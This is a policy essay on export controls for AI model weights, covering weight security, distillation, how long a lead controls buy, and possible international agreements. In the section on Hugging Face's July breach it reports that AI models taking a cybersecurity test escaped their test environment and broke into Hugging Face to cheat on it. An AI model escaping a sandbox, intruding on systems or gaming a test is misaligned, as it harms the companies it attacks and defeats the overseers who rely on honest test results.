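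Weights are easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* observes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that it is difficult to move such a large file out of a building unnoticed. Two proposals from 2026 aim for level 5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for AI data centres. They want to keep updating it and to make it compatible with productive work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres built for running finished models, divided into strictly separated parts linked by devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such centres now with proven technology.

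RAND also concedes that such a building has limited connections and fixed software, which makes it unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that sold the same model to the public would still need copies in ordinary data centres, and thieves could try to steal those.

### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. It opens accounts, sends the model many tasks, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Bad answers are fairly easy to identify when the task is writing code, because the developer can run the code to see whether it works. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at $25 per million tokens.

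RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods of theft, but a licence requirement for weights does not prevent it, because someone copying a model this way needs only accounts, not the weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a similar point about the US government's complaints against Chinese developers in July 2026, which described misconduct involving smuggled chips and fraudulent access to APIs.

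That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports the accusation along with two people's doubts about how much distillation matters. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert thought people overstated the effect of distillation, and that it was becoming less important as training methods changed.

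Ball's doubt carries some weight because it goes against his employer's interest in having customers believe that Chinese rivals can only copy. But one of the anonymous sources partly blamed the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 on American safeguards against distillation, which suggests that distillation helps. Kratsios may be right that Moonshot distilled American models on a large scale, even if most of Kimi K3's ability came from Moonshot's own training.

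Hacking skill is probably harder to distil than general skill. If a closed model's safeguards block requests for exploits, someone distilling it collects examples of ordinary programming and planning instead. Those abilities also help with hacking, but Z.AI still had to train GLM-5.3 in purpose-built environments to find vulnerabilities.

### Independent training

Other developers can train a comparable model themselves if they have chips, data and good methods, and the methods leak more easily than the weights do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways they can leak. A useful idea may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and an employee who changes jobs may take it along. Protecting such ideas against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication,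 which would make ordinary research much harder.

A control on weights does not stop other developers from training comparable models, though controls on computing power, such as BIS's November rule, can slow them down. For most attackers, the delay lasts until one capable developer chooses to publish a comparable model, which they can then download.

### How many months the control itself adds

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, and four to five months later an open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, came close to it at writing exploits. The delay came from Anthropic's decision not to publish the weights and the time Z.AI needed to catch up. Export controls did not contribute, because BIS was not enforcing ECCN 4E091 at the time and the June order concerned two later models. An enforced control would have made a difference only if Anthropic would otherwise have sent the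 weights abroad and attackers had then obtained them there.

A simple formula puts this in numbers:

expected months gained = *q* × (*L* − *t*)

*L* is the lag until a comparable open model appears. *q* is the chance that, without the control, the weights would escape through an export that the control would have prevented. *t* is the number of months into the lag at which they would escape. With a lag of 4.5 months, some illustrative values give:

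| Chance of escape (*q*) | Months until escape (*t*) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | About 4 days |
| 10% | 1 | About 11 days |
| 50% | 1 | 1.75 months |
| 100% | 0 | 4.5 months |

The last row is the upper limit, which applies only if the weights are certain to leak immediately. The true value of *q* was probably low for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to the model without giving them the weights. It would be higher for a developer that sold copies to hosts in many countries. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers.

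The limit applies to one model at a time. A rival developer that obtained stolen weights could study them and build its next model sooner, which would shorten later lags as well. The lag also depends on the ability in question. When GLM-5.3 came out, it was still well behind Mythos 5, so a control on Mythos 5's weights had more months of lead to protect.

A delay matters more against some attackers than others. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, from early 2025, noted that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones. A criminal group that can neither train a model nor steal one has to wait until someone publishes one. But such a group is unlikely to apply for an export licence, so the control affects it only by preventing leaks.

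### The head start for defenders

Even a few weeks' delay could be valuable if defenders use the time well. When a defender finds a flaw first, the software's maker can write a fix and users can install it. An attacker who later finds the same flaw with an open model can use it only on machines that lack the fix. A head start is therefore more useful in cybersecurity than in fields where the defence takes years to build.

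Project Glasswing's partners were finding decades-old flaws with Mythos Preview months before anyone could download a comparable model. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, Uren's newsletter reported that the Linux kernel project had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. AI tools had probably found them, though nobody had confirmed it. The figure doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many computers received the fixes.

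Users have to install a fix before it protects them, and many are slow to do so. RAND's list of ways to steal weights begins with attacks on software that has a fix available but that the victim has not updated. How much a delay helps depends on this speed. Suppose that a fix comes out on the first day of the lag and that half of the machines still lacking it install it in each fixed period:

| Time for half the remaining machines to update | Unpatched after 4.5 months | Unpatched after 5.5 months |
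|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 2% |
| 3 months | 35% | 28% |
| 12 months | 77% | 73% |

An extra month helps most in the middle row of the table, where users update at a moderate speed. If they update quickly, nearly all machines are patched before the extra month begins, and if they update slowly, most are still exposed when it ends. In practice, fixes come out throughout the lag, so defenders have less time to install them than the table assumes.

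Fixes can help attackers too, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. A programme that finds and fixes hundreds of flaws therefore also publishes hundreds of hints for attacking anyone who has not updated. That is still better than leaving the flaws for attackers to find, but the head start has to be long enough for defenders to find the flaws and for users to install the fixes.

Glasswing is good evidence for releasing a strong model to defenders first. It is much weaker evidence for export controls, because Anthropic created the head start by choosing its customers and keeping the weights. The one export control the government enforced, the June order, reduced that head start by cutting off Glasswing's partners. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for intermediate options.

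### Users who turn to open models

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages if its safeguards failed. They still think denying access to American models does more harm than good, because it shows foreign governments and companies that the United States can cut them off overnight.

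Graylin and Rosenwasser point to three announcements after the June order, which they describe as responses to American policy. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promoted its borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

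The order may well have influenced the timing and the advertising, but Z.AI could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. The usage figures also need careful reading. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The growth began long before the order, and low prices explain at least part of it. The figures also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

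Their argument is also mainly about hosted access, which ECCN 4E091 did not restrict. A control limited to weights would annoy far fewer people. It would still annoy governments and companies that want to run a model on their own hardware so that no foreign power can switch it off. But if the United States refused a Brazilian ministry a copy of a closed American model, the ministry could download a Chinese one the same day. Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think already build on Qwen, a Chinese model.

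A ministry's switch from an American model to a Chinese one matters less for cyber risk than for trade. It gives attackers no new ability, since they can download the Chinese model too. But the American developer loses a customer that it might have required to guard the weights, and the Chinese developer gains a reason to keep publishing its own. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: give the model away, sell services around it and profit from the customer's dependence. Just Security warned in August that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the many institutions that cannot afford to train their own models towards Chinese ones.

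### Hugging Face's July breach

Defenders sometimes need open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. To get AI help in working out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked these requests because the models' developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

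Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. The model went through a log of more than 17,000 events and helped the company reconstruct the timeline, identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours rather than days. None of the sensitive data had to leave the company's machines.

Uren uses the episode to argue against banning open models, and it is a good argument for that. It is not evidence against a control on closed weights, since Hugging Face is an American company and the obstacle was the developers' safeguards. A vetted account with fewer safeguards, like those Anthropic gave Glasswing partners, might also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had held one before the attack and been willing to send its data to another company. Many smaller victims would have neither the account nor the time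 to apply for one. For them, an open model is a useful fallback even if it is months behind the best closed ones.

### Controls before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control of weights once they are public. An effective control therefore has to come before publication. Depending on how capability spreads, a government can restrict the chips developers need for training, require the hosts of closed models to detect distillation, make developers protect their weights from theft, or review a model before its developer publishes it.

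Protection against theft looks the most neglected of these measures. It preserves whatever head start a closed model gives, without taking the model away from legitimate customers or requiring foreign governments to accept American licensing. It would do nothing about open models, and the highest security levels would be expensive. But a developer at security level 2 or 3 can improve its security a good deal before it needs measures that interfere with ordinary business.

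In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of U.S. AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. BIS has already written much of what a basic rule would need. Its 2025 conditions on dedicated machines, connection speeds and staff checks applied to weights stored in places such as Singapore, and Congress could require the same for weights stored in the United States.

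## Whether states could control weights together

A control on weights would be harder to undercut if every state with capable developers shared it. Whether it would then limit cyberattacks depends on five conditions:

- The states agree on which weights are dangerous enough to control.
- Every state with a developer capable of producing such weights takes part.
- The control covers publication as well as private transfers.
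- The states can detect transfers that break the rules.
- Holding the weights back leads to fewer or weaker attacks.

An export control could miss a few private transfers and still be useful, but if a model's weights are published even once, anyone can get them.

### Agreeing on which weights count

Governments have started to measure AI models' hacking ability in compatible ways. The British and American institutes reached similar estimates for GLM-5.2 by different methods. Their joint test of Kimi K3 showed that officials can assess a foreign model without having its weights.

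States are further from agreeing on a rule. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain in July 2025 and found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. The US and Chinese governments have since used the same compute threshold, but it is a poor guide to hacking ability.

The US executive order of June 2026 added another difficulty by making the benchmarks for cyber capability classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, and contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which evaluates models under powers set out in published law. Few governments would restrict one of their own companies because of a model's score on another country's secret test. Partner governments could publish the scoring rules and keep only the test tasks secret.

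### Which states have to take part

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. This matters more than how many states join. Suppose that five developers could each match a certain closed model and publish the result, at random times and independently of one another. If developer *i* would take *m*ᵢ months on average, the average wait for the first publication is:

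average wait = 1 ÷ (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂ + 1/*m*₃ + 1/*m*₄ + 1/*m*₅)

A control removes the developers it binds from the sum. The table compares five developers who take 20 months each with a group in which one takes 5 months and the others take 80 each.

| Developers bound by the control | Average wait, all equally fast | Average wait, one much faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Four (the slower ones, if speeds differ) | 20 months | 5 months |
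| One (the fastest, if speeds differ) | 5 months | 20 months |

These figures are invented, but a coalition of the United States and its allies would probably resemble the case of binding the four slower developers, and would gain about a month. Without China, the other states could still make theft and resale harder, but they would do little to delay when attackers can download a strong model.

### Whether the control reaches publication

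Publication is the weakest condition, because US rules and Wassenaar's lists exempt it and China's October draft would permit it almost automatically. Many governments have also publicly supported openness. Özcan and colleagues note that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, though the United States and Britain did not sign.

American politics also make it difficult to restrict open models. According to Just Security, the Diffusion Rule left them out partly because of the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models and was vetoed. Even if Congress overcame that resistance, the First Amendment might limit what it could do. The United States could therefore promise China that it would restrict the publication of weights, only for American courts to strike the restriction down.

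In July 2026 Uren thought both governments were planning to restrict open-weight models. Z.AI and Moonshot have shown that developers can delay a release or reduce a model's hacking ability before release, but both companies acted voluntarily and planned to publish eventually.

### Detecting transfers

Publishing a model is the most damaging kind of transfer, because it gives the model to every criminal group with enough hardware. It is also the easiest to detect, because anyone can see it. Private transfers are much harder to find. An official could carry an encrypted drive to another country without anyone outside the two governments knowing, though that would give the model to only one more state.

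Other members would also detect a publication of weights too late to undo it. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade this. A government might also let a domestic developer's weights leak and blame thieves, and other members would struggle to prove otherwise.

Members would need to know which unpublished models to control. The EU has not solved this even for companies subject to its own law, and checking an uncooperative foreign laboratory would be harder. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which signatories complain to European leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and they support Canada's proposal for an international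 Technology Stability Board.

### Whether withholding weights reduces attacks

The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches reportedly ran a DeepSeek model, and the Firefox experiment used GLM-5.3. Both cases support the idea that access to weights matters. If the models had been closed, their users would have had to use the developers' servers, where someone could have noticed and stopped them.

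But attackers also misuse models whose weights they do not have. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and the group's own scaffolding to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. RUSI also worries that attention to the most capable models distracts from basic weaknesses, such as poor authentication and susceptibility to phishing, which attackers can exploit with little help from AI.

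Other incidents are harder to assign to either side. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators were still working on the case. Whether weight controls could have helped depends on whether the attackers ran an open model, misused a hosted one or needed neither.

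Withholding weights would mainly hinder groups that can neither get their own model nor keep an account with a hosted one for long. The total number of attacks might hardly change, because many do not require an advanced model.

### A Wassenaar listing

The obvious place for a joint control is Wassenaar's dual-use list, which members can change only by consensus. The law firm Hogan Lovells says Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) describes a document in which Montenegro's government accuses Russia of obstructing new members as well.

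The system still works for less contentious items. In December 2025 members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement mentions no AI models. Weights are more like the advanced technologies on which members have failed to agree. Russia also has little reason to help the United States keep such models scarce, though it might reconsider if criminals used them to attack Russian companies.

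Even if Russia agreed to list model weights, the listing would not meet the conditions on membership and publication. China and the United Arab Emirates do not belong to the group, and its members would have to agree by consensus to narrow the public-domain exemption.

### Parallel controls by like-minded states

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the EU and a growing number of states now control items that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had proposed controlling but could not agree on.

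The United States encouraged this in September 2024 with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets American exporters ship an item without a licence application to a country that has adopted an equivalent national control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). BIS decides which countries qualify item by item. Its table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), listed ten countries for quantum computers but only Britain, Finland and Italy for certain metal 3D printers, and had no entry for model weights.

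This arrangement would suit weights better than the Diffusion Rule's fixed list of 18 favoured destinations. Under that list, Poland had no way to get its companies the same treatment as German ones, but under the 2024 method it could qualify by adopting the control. This would give countries a practical reason to join, and each new member would license its own companies instead of leaving that to Washington.

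European practice has moved the same way. Seven EU states, including France and Germany, adopted national lists of emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells. In November 2025, the EU added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items to its common list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that some of these items had the support of EU members but not the unanimous agreement needed in the international regimes. In December 2025, Britain replaced its national entries with a "500 series" to match, as the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) sets out. The same quantum computer is now listed under entry 4A506 in Britain and 4A906 in the United States.

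The EU and Britain both widened their export control lists again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists more chips and chipmaking tools among the EU's additions. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of an official notice, describes changes due on 1 December to British controls on advanced computing and semiconductor equipment. Neither source describes a control on model weights.

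The main problem with joint control is speed. The EU listed quantum computers 14 months after the United States did. The 2026 update to the EU's control list was announced on 14 September and took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Open models can catch up within months, so an open substitute could be available before the weights are listed. A single government can act faster. If France listed certain weights, other EU states could then require licences for them too, under a procedure described in Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

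Parallel controls could protect closed American and European weights from resale and careless storage, but they would not bind Chinese developers, whose releases matter most to attackers looking for an open model.

### An understanding that includes China

Britain has proposed the broadest agreement so far. In September 2026 Burnham offered his country as an honest broker for a global AI deal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), described a "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

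- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal does not mention model weights, open releases or export controls, but its last aim could justify a control on weights, and the independent checks could supply the tests that control would need. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it has little domestic legislation to offer as a model.

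The G20 includes China, but it also includes Russia and works by consensus. China has also helped to build the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. A day later, President Xi welcomed it in a speech that also encouraged open-source AI, so it seems an unlikely place to negotiate limits on open models.

China and the United States have a common interest, since both have cited AI-assisted cyberattacks as a reason for export controls. They might bargain over computing power. Under its November rule, BIS could approve chip rentals for Chinese developers that kept their most dangerous weights private. The extra computing power would also let those developers serve their own customers, which would remove one of their reasons to publish weights.

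BIS restricts chips for military reasons as well as cyber ones. Washington would give up part of a working control in return for a promise China could withdraw at any time.

### Minimum terms

A workable agreement could be quite short. It would need at least these terms:

1. **Scope.** The control covers the weights of any model that writes complete exploits in a set share of attempts, say 5 per cent, on a secret collection of real flaws. Testers first remove the model's refusals and train it on hacking tasks. A low compute threshold decides which models to test.
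2. **Transfers.** Sending covered weights to another country requires a licence, and so does publishing them.
3. **Trusted storage.** A developer may store covered weights in another member state without a licence if the site meets common security standards.
4. **Notice.** A developer tells its government 30 days before publishing a model that might be covered. Other members may test the model on the developer's servers.
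5. **Hosted access.** The agreement does not restrict ordinary use of hosted models, and members give one another notice before cutting off access.
6. **Expiry.** The restriction on each model ends after a year unless the members renew it.

The control has an expiry date because other developers will eventually produce something comparable, which limits what the control can realistically achieve. The date also avoids the Diffusion Rule's approach of tying the control to the best open model.

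### A closed model stored in Finland

Suppose an American developer wants to put a closed model in a Finnish data centre to serve European customers. The model writes working exploits in 15 per cent of attempts, so the controls cover its weights. Because Finland is a member, the developer needs no licence if the site meets the security standards.

A Finnish cloud company later wants to run a copy of the model in Brazil, which has not joined. It has to apply to the Finnish authorities, who can refuse or insist on strict security. Brazilian customers can still use the model through the Finnish servers. Under the Diffusion Rule, the United States claimed authority over transfers like this one between Finland and Brazil. Here it does not need to, because Finland enforces the same restriction itself.

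The agreement works well in this case because everyone involved is known and wants to keep the weights private. That also limits how much the agreement adds. The remaining danger is theft, so most of its benefit would come from the security standards.

### A Chinese developer about to publish

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to publish a model like GLM-5.3. That model wrote working exploits in about 12 per cent of attempts, even without special retraining, so the controls would cover it if the agreed test were about as difficult.

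If China has joined, the developer gives notice and British or American testers can check the result on the developer's servers. The Chinese government must then refuse to license publication. The developer may still sell hosted access and give vetted security companies an early version, as Z.AI did. It could also reduce the model's hacking ability and apply again, but the model would still have to pass the retraining test.

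China would give up the most, because its company would lose the publicity and influence that open releases bring. China would have little reason to accept a ban on publication unless American developers faced the same ban or China got something else in return.

If China has not joined, the agreement gives other states no power over a Chinese developer's release of model weights. They can still ask the developer to wait, restrict its access to chips or prepare their defences. Once the weights are public, the members' own restrictions on comparable models are much less useful.

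### States' own use of their models

An agreement between states to control exports of weights would leave each government free to attack others with its own models. An export control applies when an item leaves a country or reaches a foreign recipient. If an intelligence agency runs a domestic model in a domestic data centre and uses it to break into a foreign ministry, the weights stay in the country, so the agency needs no export licence.

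Joint control of weights could therefore reduce the number of capable attackers without weakening the strongest ones. It might also widen the gap between the strongest attackers and the rest. In June 2026 federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 while most foreign organisations were still waiting, and a lasting agreement on weights could preserve that kind of advantage for years.

This limit makes an agreement easier to reach, since the United States and China could each restrict others without giving up their own capabilities. It also makes the agreement look unfair to other states. To limit attacks by governments, states would need separate commitments on use, such as a promise not to attack hospitals or power grids. They would also have to find out who was behind any attack that broke those commitments.

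### States that depend on open models

Countries that use open models to avoid depending on a foreign government would have reason to object to limits on publishing them. RUSI expects the June order to increase interest in open and national models, and points to Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and a British industrial group planning a "fully sovereign" model. According to Lawfare, even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they can control their own fate.

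European companies have similar fears. In November 2026 the head of the French developer Mistral warned that Europe might lose access to the best American and Chinese models (dpa-AFX, *KI als Kriegswaffe?*, 2026). Mistral benefits when customers worry about this, but the June order gave them reason to. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible alternative to the American and Chinese systems, in which middle powers build on open models and pool their purchasing. A ban on publishing strong weights would deprive these countries of the best models to build on.

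Supporters can reply that a control need only cover the few models with the greatest hacking ability. A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions does not need a model that writes browser exploits. Existing open models would stay available, and most national models are based on ones well below the frontier. On this view, these countries would lose little under a narrow control.

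The reply is right about most present uses, but it depends on the control staying narrow. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on hacking ability will cover more ordinary models. Models that program well also tend to be good at finding flaws, so the limit could restrict the models that software companies most want. Members could raise the limit regularly or let restrictions expire, but then the control would again only delay the spread of each ability.

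A country may accept a year's delay if it can count on hosted access in the meantime. After June 2026, a promise of access from Washington would probably not be enough. The country could ask for covered weights to be stored on its own territory, under the common security standards and a contract that kept the service running during a dispute. That would give it some of the independence it now gets from open models, but would also create another copy that thieves could steal.
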